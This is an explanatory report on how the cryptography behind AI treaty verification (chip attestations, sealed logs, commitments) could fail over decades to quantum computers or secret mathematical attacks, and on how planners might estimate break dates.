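# Keeping the Cryptography of AI Treaty Verification Secure for Decades

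## What cryptography does in AI treaty verification, and how it can fail

Cryptography is the study of methods for keeping information secret and for proving where it came from. In AI treaty verification, it would let one state check what another state's computers have been doing without seeing everything on them. No AI treaty with such checks exists yet, but researchers have described the checks in some detail. Most designs depend on digital signatures and encryption, with mathematical proofs of compliance as a more distant option. A treaty may stay in force for decades, and the algorithms behind these tools may fail before it ends.

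Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call the state that demonstrates its compliance the Prover and the state that examines the evidence the Verifier. Under many agreements, each state has to play both roles. The paper concludes that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about data center computations, but probably could after about five years of serious effort.

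Older inspection methods work poorly for AI. An inspector at a nuclear plant can measure how far the operators have enriched their uranium. Computations leave no physical traces, as *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out, so walking through a data center reveals little about what the chips did last month. The evidence has to come from the hardware while it runs, in a form that the hardware's owner cannot fake.

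### One report, from chip to archive

The following example and its figures are invented. A treaty enters into force in 2030 and forbids any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The host state runs a data center with 10,000 AI chips. On 3 March 2031, one chip performs 8.1 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. If every chip did this many every day, the data center would reach the limit in about four months, so the inspecting state wants a daily report from each chip.

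In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple propose adding a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, connected to the chip's data path and sealed in an enclosure that wipes the processor's secrets if someone tampers with it. In the example, this processor first counts the chip's operations and takes a fingerprint of the software. It computes the fingerprint with a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short value, typically 256 bits. Changing one character of the software changes the value completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same value.

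The processor then signs the report. A signature scheme uses two linked numbers called keys. The signer makes signatures with a private key, which is kept secret, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. The scheme is safe as long as nobody can compute the private key from the public one. The private key inside the chip is called its attestation key, and the signed report, which states the chip's identity and the software or work it is running, is called an attestation.

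A valid signature is of little use unless the inspecting state knows whose key made it. The chipmaker therefore issues a certificate, a signed statement that this public key belongs to this chip. Another certificate authenticates the chipmaker's key, and the chain continues up to a root key that both states accepted at the start. An attacker who can forge any one signature in the chain can insert a false chip. Every later check of a chip relies on a key or unchangeable code called the root of trust.

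The attestation then crosses the border over an encrypted link. Most of the encryption is symmetric, usually with AES, which means the sender and receiver use the same secret key. If the two computers have never shared a secret, they must first use a key exchange to agree on that key while others may be listening.

The inspecting state checks the signature and certificate chain, then files the attestation in its archive of verification records, which are any stored items used to judge compliance. Another such record is a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A commitment is a short value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The host state creates this one by hashing the weights together with a random number. It then cannot present a different model as the one it declared, and the inspecting state cannot work out the weights from the commitment.

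Another record is a sealed log of the day's work, far more detailed than the attestation. The host state encrypts the log with AES and hands over the encrypted file, to be opened only in a dispute. If only the host held the key, it could block access by claiming to have lost it. The example therefore assumes that the host encrypts the AES key under the public key of a joint disputes panel and stores the encrypted key with the log.

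Finally, the host state may attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Ammann and Dalrymple call such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI at present, so the proof in the example shows only that the daily counts from all the chips add up to less than the limit.

A state might object to sending this much abroad. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse expect resistance to chips that "call home", and they prefer hardware that enforces the rules locally. That would shrink the archive considerably, but the inspecting state would still need signatures as evidence that the hardware is genuine and runs the agreed rules.

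### What each tool rests on

The most widely used signatures and key exchanges depend on the difficulty of two problems in number theory. For RSA, the problem is factoring. An RSA public key contains a number *n*, the product of two secret primes, and a public exponent *e*. Apart from some formatting details, the signer takes the hash *h* of a message and computes *s* = *h<sup>d</sup>* mod *n*, where *d* is the private exponent and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Anyone can check that *s<sup>e</sup>* mod *n* equals *h*. Anyone who factors *n* can quickly calculate *d*.

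The other problem is the discrete logarithm, as a small key exchange shows. Two parties publicly agree on the prime 29 and the base 2. One picks the secret number 8 and sends 2<sup>8</sup> mod 29, which is 24. The other picks 5 and sends 2<sup>5</sup> mod 29, which is 3. The first party computes 3<sup>8</sup> mod 29 and the second computes 24<sup>5</sup> mod 29. Both get 7, their shared secret. An eavesdropper has seen 29, 2, 24 and 3, and needs one of the exponents to compute the secret. Trial and error finds one easily here, but is impractical when the prime has 3,000 bits. Elliptic-curve schemes apply the same idea to points on a curve, which allows much shorter keys, commonly 256 bits.

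AES and the standard hash functions don't rely on either problem. They scramble bits through many rounds, and the evidence for their security is that decades of public analysis have found no attack much better than guessing.

Quantum computers affect these two groups very differently. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that finds the period of a repeating sequence, which can be used to factor numbers. For example, dividing successive powers of 2 by 15 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8 and 1, which then repeat with a period of 4. Raising 2 to half the period and subtracting 1 gives 2<sup>2</sup> − 1 = 3, which is a factor of 15. A similar calculation usually works for large numbers, but an ordinary computer cannot find the period in any reasonable time. A large quantum computer could, and a version of the algorithm also solves discrete logarithms, including those on elliptic curves.

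Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm is a general search method and gives a much smaller speedup. It finds one item among *N* in roughly √*N* steps. Breaking a 128-bit key would therefore take about 2<sup>64</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>128</sup>, an uncomfortably small security margin, but a 256-bit key would still take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, which is far out of reach. In *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a draft plan from the US standards institute NIST, Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) therefore expected no need to replace the symmetric standards. The security firm Encryption Consulting notes that AES-256 already allows for Grover's algorithm.

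| Tool | Use in the example | Rests on | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Certificates | Factoring | Shor: broken |
| Elliptic-curve signatures | Attestations | Discrete logarithms | Shor: broken |
| Elliptic-curve key exchange | Encrypted link, key to the sealed log | Discrete logarithms | Shor: broken |
| AES-256 | Contents of the link and the log | No number-theoretic problem | Grover: strength falls from 256 to 128 bits |
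| 256-bit hash function | Fingerprints, commitments | No number-theoretic problem | Grover: work to reverse a hash falls from 2<sup>256</sup> to 2<sup>128</sup> |

A better algorithm for ordinary computers could do the same damage as Shor's. This possibility became much more concrete on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the methods. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) had already inferred from US government guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the replacements meant to resist both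 ordinary and quantum computers.

The date that matters for a treaty is the break date, the first day any party can defeat a given scheme, whether or not others know it.

### The adversary is the other party

The main adversary under a treaty is the other signatory, although the outsider who intercepts messages, assumed in most discussions of encryption, is also a concern. The other signatory has an intelligence service, a large budget and a motive that lasts as long as the rivalry. It doesn't need to intercept anything, because the treaty entitles it to the archive. In the example, the inspecting state receives 10,000 sealed logs a day.

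On 2 December 2026, three US government bodies concerned with cybersecurity, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, said the recent advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda suggests the phrase may describe an attack that already works but that few organizations can afford. If so, the statement offers some reassurance to ordinary users but none to a treaty designer, because a rival great power could afford the attack.

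The host state is also an adversary, since it owns the chips and gains most from a false report. It has reason to break the system to deceive the inspecting state, while the inspecting state has reason to break it to read what the host has sealed. When each state is both host and inspector, each has both motives.

### What a break does to secrecy, signatures and proofs

Suppose that in 2040 the inspecting state learns to break the scheme that protects the keys to the sealed logs. AES itself is still secure, but the AES key for each log is stored beside it under the broken scheme, so the state can now read every log since 2031. Encrypting the logs again under a stronger algorithm would not help the host, because the inspecting state would still have the old copies. Cryptographers call this strategy of storing encrypted data until the encryption can be broken "harvest now, decrypt later". The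 host's only defense is to choose strong enough encryption before it hands over the data.

Signature failures do less damage, at least at first, because an inspecting state checks an attestation when it arrives. If the chips change to a new signature scheme in 2038 and the old one is broken in 2040, a forger cannot use the old keys to sign new reports, because the inspecting state no longer accepts those keys. But Valsorda observes that authentication becomes secure only once no vulnerable trust anchors remain. A forger could still succeed if the inspecting state forgot to remove a single old root key.

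The date on an attestation is only part of the signed text, so anyone who later recovers the chip's attestation key can backdate a report. In 2040, they can write a report dated 3 March 2031, insert the fingerprint of a forbidden training program, and sign it with a signature that will pass every check. The inspecting state could use this to fabricate a violation, and the host could replace an embarrassing report with a harmless one. The host could also disown a genuine incriminating report, without forging anything, by pointing out that forgery has become possible. Unlike a loss of secrecy, this damage can still be prevented after the record is made, if someone establishes its date by stronger means before the old scheme fails.

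The proof of compliance depends on soundness, the property that a false statement cannot be given a proof that passes the check. A host that breaks the mathematics behind soundness can exceed the limit and still supply a valid-looking proof that it did not. Because the zero-knowledge property hides the underlying counts, the inspecting state cannot detect the fraud from the proof. Only separate evidence, such as the attestations or the site's electricity use, could reveal it. A host could also cheat on a commitment that relies on discrete logarithms instead of a hash. If it can compute those logarithms, it can open the commitment to a different model from the one it declared.

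Changing the proof system in time stops new false proofs, much as new keys stop new forgeries. Proofs that the inspecting state received before the break date remain good evidence if it can show when they arrived. But a host with a secret attack would not announce the break date, so the inspecting state would not know which proofs to doubt.

### Treaties, chips and standards compared

Past arms control treaties have lasted about as long as cryptographic standards, which is an uncomfortable match.

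| Treaty or standard | Dates | Span |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | In force 1970, extended without limit in 1995 | 56 years so far |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 to 2002 | 30 years |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988 to 2019 | 31 years |
| New START | 2011 to 2026 | 15 years |
| RSA | 1978, still accepted with longer keys | 48 years so far |
| DES, the predecessor of AES | 1977; a purpose-built machine found a key within three days in 1998 | 21 years |
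| SHA-1, a hash function | 1995; researchers published two files with the same hash in 2017 | 22 years |
| P-256, an elliptic curve | 2000; US guidance turned against it in December 2026 | 26 years |

The date for P-256 comes from Valsorda's *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). These spans are only a rough guide. RSA survived because users kept lengthening its keys, and the short keys used in its early years were broken long ago. Critics thought DES's key was too short from the start.

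Official advice has changed faster than the standards themselves. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) recounts that in 2005 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, urged users to move from RSA to elliptic curves. In 2015, it told those who had not yet moved to avoid spending much on doing so, because quantum-resistant algorithms were coming. The advice to adopt elliptic curves had lasted ten years, less time than New START was in force. NIST released the first quantum-resistant algorithms in 2024.

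Replacing an algorithm is also slow. Moody and colleagues estimate that a new standard usually takes 10 to 20 years to reach full use. NIST's final plan is to remove quantum-vulnerable public-key algorithms from its standards by 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). A determined organization can go faster, as Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to do by moving their own systems off these algorithms by mid-2027. Two rival states probably cannot go faster than usual, because they must agree on each step.

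AI chips have much shorter lives. Large cloud companies have recently depreciated their servers over about five or six years, although some chips stay in use for longer. A 30-year treaty would therefore span perhaps five generations of hardware. Each new generation is a chance to install a new root of trust, which helps with signatures but doesn't protect logs already in the archive.

In the example, the chip that reported in March 2031 might retire in 2037, and its attestation key has to resist forgery in live use only until then. The attestation the chip made in 2031 has to remain credible until the treaty ends, say in 2060. The sealed log may need protection for much longer. According to SMBlog, the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more. By that measure, the encryption chosen in 2031 would have to hold until at least 2106.

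## Estimating how long today's signatures and key exchange will hold

As far as the public knows, nobody has built a quantum computer that can break RSA or elliptic curves. To estimate when one will exist, a treaty designer needs to know how large the machine must be and how fast the hardware is growing. Researchers have studied the required size in detail, but they have only rough estimates of the growth rate. The resulting date is an upper limit on how long these schemes will hold, because the undisclosed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 might let someone break the schemes sooner on an ordinary computer.

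### Physical and logical qubits

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. The devices that serve as qubits, such as small superconducting circuits or single atoms, are called physical qubits, and they are unreliable. Most attack designs assume that about one operation in 1,000 goes wrong, but breaking RSA takes billions of operations.

Error correction spreads the information in one logical qubit over many physical qubits and continually checks them for errors. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) describes a design from Google that would break RSA-2048, which is RSA with a 2048-bit *n*, using about 1,400 logical qubits. Most of these are idle at any moment and take up 430 physical qubits each, while the 131 active ones take up 1,352 each. With the work area included, the design needs 897,864 physical qubits.

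Much of the work area prepares Toffoli gates, operations that flip one bit if two others are both 1. They are slow and need a lot of hardware on an error-corrected machine, so their number largely determines how long an attack takes.

### RSA-2048 from 2012 to 2025

In 2012, Austin Fowler and colleagues estimated that breaking an RSA key of about 2048 bits would take roughly a billion physical qubits and a day. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, reduced the estimate to 20 million qubits and eight hours. Gidney's 2025 design would need fewer than a million qubits and about five days.

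The 2019 and 2025 papers assume the same hardware: a square grid of qubits that interact only with their neighbors, a failure in one gate out of 1,000, an error check every microsecond, and control electronics that take 10 microseconds to react to a measurement. The twentyfold reduction in qubits therefore came entirely from better algorithms and error correction. Older methods kept a full 2,048-bit number in the machine. Gidney's method works with remainders after division by small primes, which need only about 20 bits each, and then combines them approximately. It also packs idle qubits more densely. In exchange, the attack needs about twice as many Toffoli gates as in 2019, and it consists of about nine runs of 12 hours each.

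### Elliptic curves need a smaller machine

Elliptic-curve keys are easier for a quantum computer to break than RSA keys because they are much shorter. In March 2026, a team led by Google described two attacks on secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses, in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026). The team estimated that one attack would need at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Either would fit on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, under much the same hardware assumptions as Gidney's.

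At 10 microseconds per gate plus a 50% allowance, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes to run. Half of this work does not depend on the victim's key, so an attacker can do it in advance and then break a new key in about nine minutes.

Babbush and colleagues kept their circuits secret and published a zero-knowledge proof that they had them. Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026) note in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* that *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* openly presented comparable circuits soon afterward, in June. Entrants to a public leaderboard then improved the main step of the attack, reducing the product of its qubit and Toffoli gate counts by 86%.

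That last figure comes from *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026), in which Guang, Xiong and colleagues used AI agents to design an attack split into many short runs. A short run leaves less time for errors, so the machine can be less reliable. Their best version uses 102 runs, each with 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates.

Researchers have done less to optimize attacks on P-256, the curve in the US standards, than on secp256k1, which is the same size. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that 2,330 logical qubits and 126 billion Toffoli gates suffice to break P-256 with a probability of at least two thirds. These figures are upper bounds, and the actual requirements are probably far lower.

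Other teams estimate that much smaller machines would be enough if built with different hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumes qubits made from atoms that lasers can move around. This lets distant qubits interact, so error correction needs fewer qubits. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) assumes superconducting circuits that strongly suppress one of the two main kinds of error.

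| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time | Main hardware assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler and colleagues, 2012 | RSA, about 2,000 bits | About 1 billion | About a day | Fixed grid |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Fixed grid |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Fixed grid |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | secp256k1 | Under 500,000 | About 20 minutes | Fixed grid |
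| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | P-256 | 26,000 | About 10 days | Movable atoms, one error check per millisecond |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | About 3 days | One type of error almost absent |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | secp256k1 | About 30,000 | About an hour | One type of error almost absent |

A slow machine that takes 10 days to break each key would be nearly as dangerous to a treaty as a fast one. In the invented data center described earlier, the attacker needs to break only the root key, not the attestation keys of all 10,000 chips, which would take 274 years. The sealed logs are just as exposed because they all depend on the disputes panel's public key. If that is an elliptic-curve key, a single 10-day calculation would open them all.

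### Where the machines stand

Żarski and colleagues put today's devices at hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits. Logical qubits are harder to count because laboratories use the term for different things. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a machine that made 30 logical qubits from 80 atoms but could only detect errors, not correct them. *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (Quantum.world, 2026) reports that Quantinuum and JPMorganChase ran an algorithm on 12 error-corrected logical qubits made from 97 physical ones, but they did not show that the whole computation could tolerate faults. The largest recent figure is 70 logical qubits, in a 15-minute calculation that Rojas (2026) describes in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*.

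An attack on a 256-bit curve needs around 1,200 logical qubits, and they must be far more reliable than today's. *"A new record in quantum error correction"* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Quantinuum's Helios processor set an error-correction record in November 2026, with a failure rate of 0.0005%, or one in 200,000. Gidney's design allows each logical qubit about one error in 10<sup>15</sup> rounds of checking. The two rates may not measure the same thing, but they differ by a factor of about five billion.

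### The skeptics' case

Recent experiments count against the mathematician Gil Kalai's long-standing argument that noise will prevent large quantum computers from working at all. If the hardware's error rate is below a certain threshold, error correction makes a logical qubit more reliable as more physical qubits are added. Cain and colleagues cite atom experiments with error rates at half that threshold.

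A more modest skepticism is harder to dismiss, because the smallest designs combine abilities that no single machine has shown. For instance, experimenters have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array, but they did not compute with them, and the most precise operations between atoms have so far covered only a few hundred at a time. Recent atom machines also took several milliseconds for each round of error checks, while the 10-day estimate assumes one millisecond. The cat-qubit design needs a qubit to go about 100 years without one type of error, far longer than anyone has measured. If a qubit could go only an hour, the design would need twice as many qubits. Several of these researchers also have a commercial reason for optimism, because they work for companies that build the hardware, Oratomic for the atoms and Alice & Bob for the cat qubits.

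A design that uses fewer qubits can also be harder to build. Babbush and colleagues discuss one that would break RSA-2048 with fewer than 100,000 superconducting qubits, but each qubit would need connections to ten others. They consider a plain grid of half a million qubits the more feasible way to break elliptic-curve cryptography.

These are good reasons to doubt a break by 2030, and Gidney does not expect one by then either, but they give much less support for relying on P-256 until 2050.

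### What the experts expect

The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, published in March 2026, surveyed 26 specialists from universities and industry on how likely a code-breaking quantum computer is within various periods. They answered in broad probability bands, so the average chance is 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within 15, depending on whether each band is read at its low or high end. About half the experts put the ten-year chance near 50% or higher, according to *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years* (2026). The average has risen over time. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* put the ten-year chance at about 31%, up from 27% the year before.

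Twenty-six people is a small sample, and they work in the field they are judging. The *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* disclosed that evolutionQ, the company that runs the survey with the institute, also sells quantum-safe products.

The survey may also understate the danger to a treaty, for two reasons. First, the experts answered before Google's elliptic-curve paper and the atom paper appeared at the end of March. Second, the 2023 edition defined the threat as a machine that breaks RSA-2048 within 24 hours. Gidney's machine would take five days and so would not count, but an intelligence service with an archive to decrypt would be willing to wait a week.

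### Do falling estimates predict a date?

The estimated number of physical qubits needed to break RSA fell by a factor of about 1,100 from 2012 to 2025, halving roughly every 15 or 16 months. At that rate, the attack would need only 1,400 physical qubits by about 2037. Gidney's design uses that many logical qubits, so none would be left for error correction. The trend therefore has to slow down well before then, and Gidney sees no way to save another factor of ten on the same hardware assumptions.

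The estimates give the size of the machine needed, but predicting when a machine that large will exist also requires a growth rate for the hardware. The next table assumes that the best machine in 2026 has 1,000 physical qubits of sufficient quality. It then applies two invented growth rates, with the number of qubits doubling every year or every two years.

| Machine needed | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years |
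|---|---|---|
| 26,000 atoms (P-256) | 2031 | 2035 |
| 500,000 superconducting qubits (secp256k1) | 2035 | 2044 |
| 20 million superconducting qubits (RSA-2048, 2019 design) | 2040 | 2055 |

The growth rate matters about as much as the design, and nobody knows what the growth rate will be. Babbush and colleagues doubt that counting qubits is useful at all, because progress comes in jumps when engineers overcome an obstacle. For the same reason, they warn against waiting for someone to break a small key first, since a machine may be able to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key soon after a 32-bit one. They also expect laboratories to publish less as they get closer.

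Falling estimates are a good reason to make a planning date earlier, but they are not enough to set the date. A treaty designer should work with an early date and a late one.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, one of the survey's two authors, proposed a simple test. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secure, *y* the number of years needed to move to new algorithms, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old ones. There will be trouble if

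*x* + *y* > *z*.

The migration time counts because the system keeps producing vulnerable data until the change is complete.

Suppose two states sign a 25-year treaty in 2028 and initially use elliptic-curve cryptography. All the figures in this example are assumptions. The earliest and latest break dates for elliptic curves in the table above are 2031 and 2044, so *z* is 3 or 16 years. Each encrypted record must stay secret for 25 years, and replacing the encryption takes five years.

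For attestation keys, *x* is close to zero, since the inspecting state checks each report when it arrives. But migration is slower because the keys are in hardware. If the host state installs chips with the old scheme until 2031 and each chip serves for six years, the last one retires in 2037, so *y* is 9 years.

| | *x* | *y* | *x* + *y* | Break in 2031 (*z* = 3) | Break in 2044 (*z* = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
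| Encrypted records | 25 | 5 | 30 | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation keys | 0 | 9 | 9 | Fails | Holds, with 7 years to spare |

Even with the late date, the encrypted records would not stay secret long enough. A log sealed in 2028 should stay secret until 2053, but the inspecting state would be able to read it in 2044. Faster migration would not save that log, because it needs 25 years of secrecy and its encryption would last only 16. The only solution is never to seal a record with elliptic curves alone.

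The attestation keys fail only with the early date, when the host could forge reports from the remaining old chips for six years. With the late date, the inspecting state stops accepting the old keys long before anyone can forge with them. Withdrawing trust in this way does not work for files, because a state cannot take back a file that its rival has already copied. This result covers only live reports, not the old attestations in the archive.

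Passing the test with a late date gives little reassurance, because by the experts' figures the chance of a break before the last old chip retires in 2037 is between a third and a half.

### Official deadlines and a chip designed today

Most governments have settled on dates between 2030 and 2035 for moving to post-quantum cryptography. NIST's 2024 draft plan would discourage the use of RSA-2048 and other schemes of similar strength after 2030, ahead of NIST's 2035 ban. US federal agencies have a transition deadline of 2031 (Coker 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). A nonbinding roadmap from the G7's Cyber Expert Group suggests 2030 to 2032 for critical financial systems and 2035 for the rest. South Korea plans to convert its national systems by 2035.

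The strictest and nearest deadline is 1 January 2027, when CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms for national security systems, generally begins to apply to newly bought equipment. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that on 2 December 2026 the agency urged operators to move even faster. The other governments set their dates before that warning and may well bring them forward.

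A treaty chip designed today might go into production in 2029 and remain in service until 2035 or later. If it supported only elliptic curves, it would already have missed the CNSA 2.0 date when it left the factory, and it would miss the federal deadline two years later. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the NSA also warned that some equipment bought now may be impossible to secure later.

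A chip's most likely weak point is its startup code, which checks the signature on all later software and can't be changed after manufacture. If this code accepts only elliptic-curve signatures, an attacker who breaks the signing key can install software that sends false reports, even if a later update has given the chip a post-quantum attestation key. Designers therefore have to build post-quantum signature checks into the startup code from the beginning. They should also leave room for a second scheme, because recent mathematical work on lattices is relevant to the security of some post-quantum schemes. Kelley (2026), in *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, sees no sign that this work has broken them.

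Żarski and colleagues find that organizations can replace key exchange now at little cost, while signatures remain harder to replace. The encrypted records, which fail Mosca's test on either date, are therefore cheaper to protect than the signatures, and the two states could require post-quantum key exchange from the first day of the treaty.

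## Planning for an attack that a rival keeps secret

Anyone can follow the published progress of quantum computers and plan for the day when one breaks RSA or elliptic curves, but a secret mathematical attack gives no such warning. In early December 2026, the US and British governments knew of weaknesses in widely used cryptography that most other governments could only guess at. If the United States and China had already been relying on signed reports under an AI treaty, only the United States would have known which signatures to doubt.

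### The disclosures of December 2026

AI companies, rather than spies, discovered the flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI said in their statement of 5 December that the flaws were in the underlying mathematics. The affected schemes therefore need to be replaced, because a software patch would not fix them. The companies reported the flaws to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the schemes or say when they made the discoveries.

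The public had first heard of the findings on 2 December, when the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. The agency called the discoveries and quantum computing together "a significant threat" in its press release, which Tsai quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). The same day, it joined ONCD and CISA in the milder statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). Valsorda's suggestion of an attack that few can afford would be consistent with both statements.

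British officials confirmed the discovery a day later. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needs a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to use it and placed it in "the domain of national security", which is also where an AI treaty belongs. The prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

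On 3 December, NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this assurance seemed to cover only lattice research that Anthropic had published on 30 November, not the secret findings. Two days after NIST's statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the secret findings are unrelated to the lattice research and do not affect the standards.

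Several organizations have since changed their own deadlines for completing the move to post-quantum cryptography.

| Organization | Earlier date | Date after the disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Several years away | First half of 2027, critical systems sooner |
| Cloudflare | 2029 | 2027 |
| NIST | 2035 | Earlier, but not yet announced |
| NCSC, for the highest-priority systems | End of 2030 | Unchanged |

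Cloudflare (2026), which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, is the most informative case because its chief executive, Matthew Prince, has confirmed that the company was briefed on the discovery. Outsiders can therefore learn more from its decision to cut two years from its schedule than from most of the commentary. Signatures are the slow part of its upgrade. According to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026), 73% of human connections to Cloudflare's network already use post-quantum key exchange, but those connections still rely on older certificates. The company hopes to be ready to issue new ones by the end of March 2027.

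### The dispute over 256-bit curves

Valsorda's belief that 256-bit elliptic curves are weak rests mainly on an instruction in the NSA's technical advisory, which asks operators to look for algorithms missing from the agency's current and previous approved lists. The agency's examples cover P-256, the popular Curve25519 family and pairing-based schemes, most of which use curves of about the same size. For root certificates, it still accepts RSA with 3,072-bit keys and P-384, a larger curve. Valsorda also thinks the attack probably runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a big advance in quantum hardware, and the NSA mentioned no such advance.

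A larger curve could survive an attack that defeats a smaller one. The best publicly known attack takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps against a 256-bit curve and 2<sup>192</sup> against a 384-bit curve. Suppose, for illustration, that a new method reduces both exponents by 40%. Breaking the smaller curve would then take about 2<sup>77</sup> steps, which a rich state could manage, while breaking the larger one would take about 2<sup>115</sup>, which is more than anyone could manage.

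Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, finds the same text inconclusive. Hurst is right that the list would look much the same with or without a new attack, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA. Valsorda did find one real change, in that the NSA now permits a hybrid key exchange it used to discourage. This is evidence of haste, but it doesn't identify the weak algorithm, and the older half of the hybrid is itself a 256-bit curve.

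Hurst also guessed that the NSA was mainly responding to AI's growing skill at mathematics and to slow federal upgrades. That was reasonable on 2 December, but the British officials and the two companies have since confirmed a specific discovery.

Most of the other evidence points to elliptic curves. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) reports hearing that P-256 is broken from an anonymous source he calls reliable, though he did not know the details. He warns that cryptographers call a scheme broken if it is weaker than they expected, even if nobody can yet attack it in practice. Steven Bellovin, writing on SMBlog, takes the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. But Prince told people to assume that RSA is affected too. According to Soghoian, former NSA official Rob Joyce thinks people are reading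 too much into the advisories.

The 256-bit curves are therefore the most likely to be broken, but no public evidence shows that RSA or P-384 is safe. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses but have not said whether they found the same ones. A treaty designer should treat all the older public-key schemes as suspect.

### China's position

Chinese state media covered the American warnings as foreign news, in Xinhua's *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (2026) and CGTN's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026). Neither was an official response from Beijing. China has a direct interest because its national signature standard, SM2, uses a 256-bit elliptic curve. Russia's standard also permits curves of that size. If the weakness affects such curves in general, the US government may know how to attack schemes that both countries use at home.

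Chinese researchers also have AI models that can find cryptographic flaws. China began a competition for new security standards in February 2025 and published 119 proposals in September 2026. In the first two months of testing, researchers in Finland and China collected 556 security findings. They credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 of these, including 25 critical ones, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). New proposals are much easier targets than elliptic curves, which cryptographers have studied for 40 years, and some of the flaws were in software rather than mathematics. Still, planners would be unwise to assume that only American companies can make the next discovery.

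### How long secret leads have lasted

History offers a few cases in which an intelligence agency knew something about cryptography that the public did not.

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, was the first to invent public-key cryptography, but it kept the work secret until 1997. James Ellis proposed the idea there in 1970, and Clifford Cocks devised what is essentially RSA in 1973. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented RSA independently in 1977.

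By 1974, IBM's designers of DES knew about differential cryptanalysis, which compares how a cipher treats pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. They strengthened DES against it but kept the method secret at the NSA's request. Eli Biham and Shamir published it in 1990. Before then, many outsiders had suspected the NSA of planting a weakness in the parts of DES that resisted this attack.

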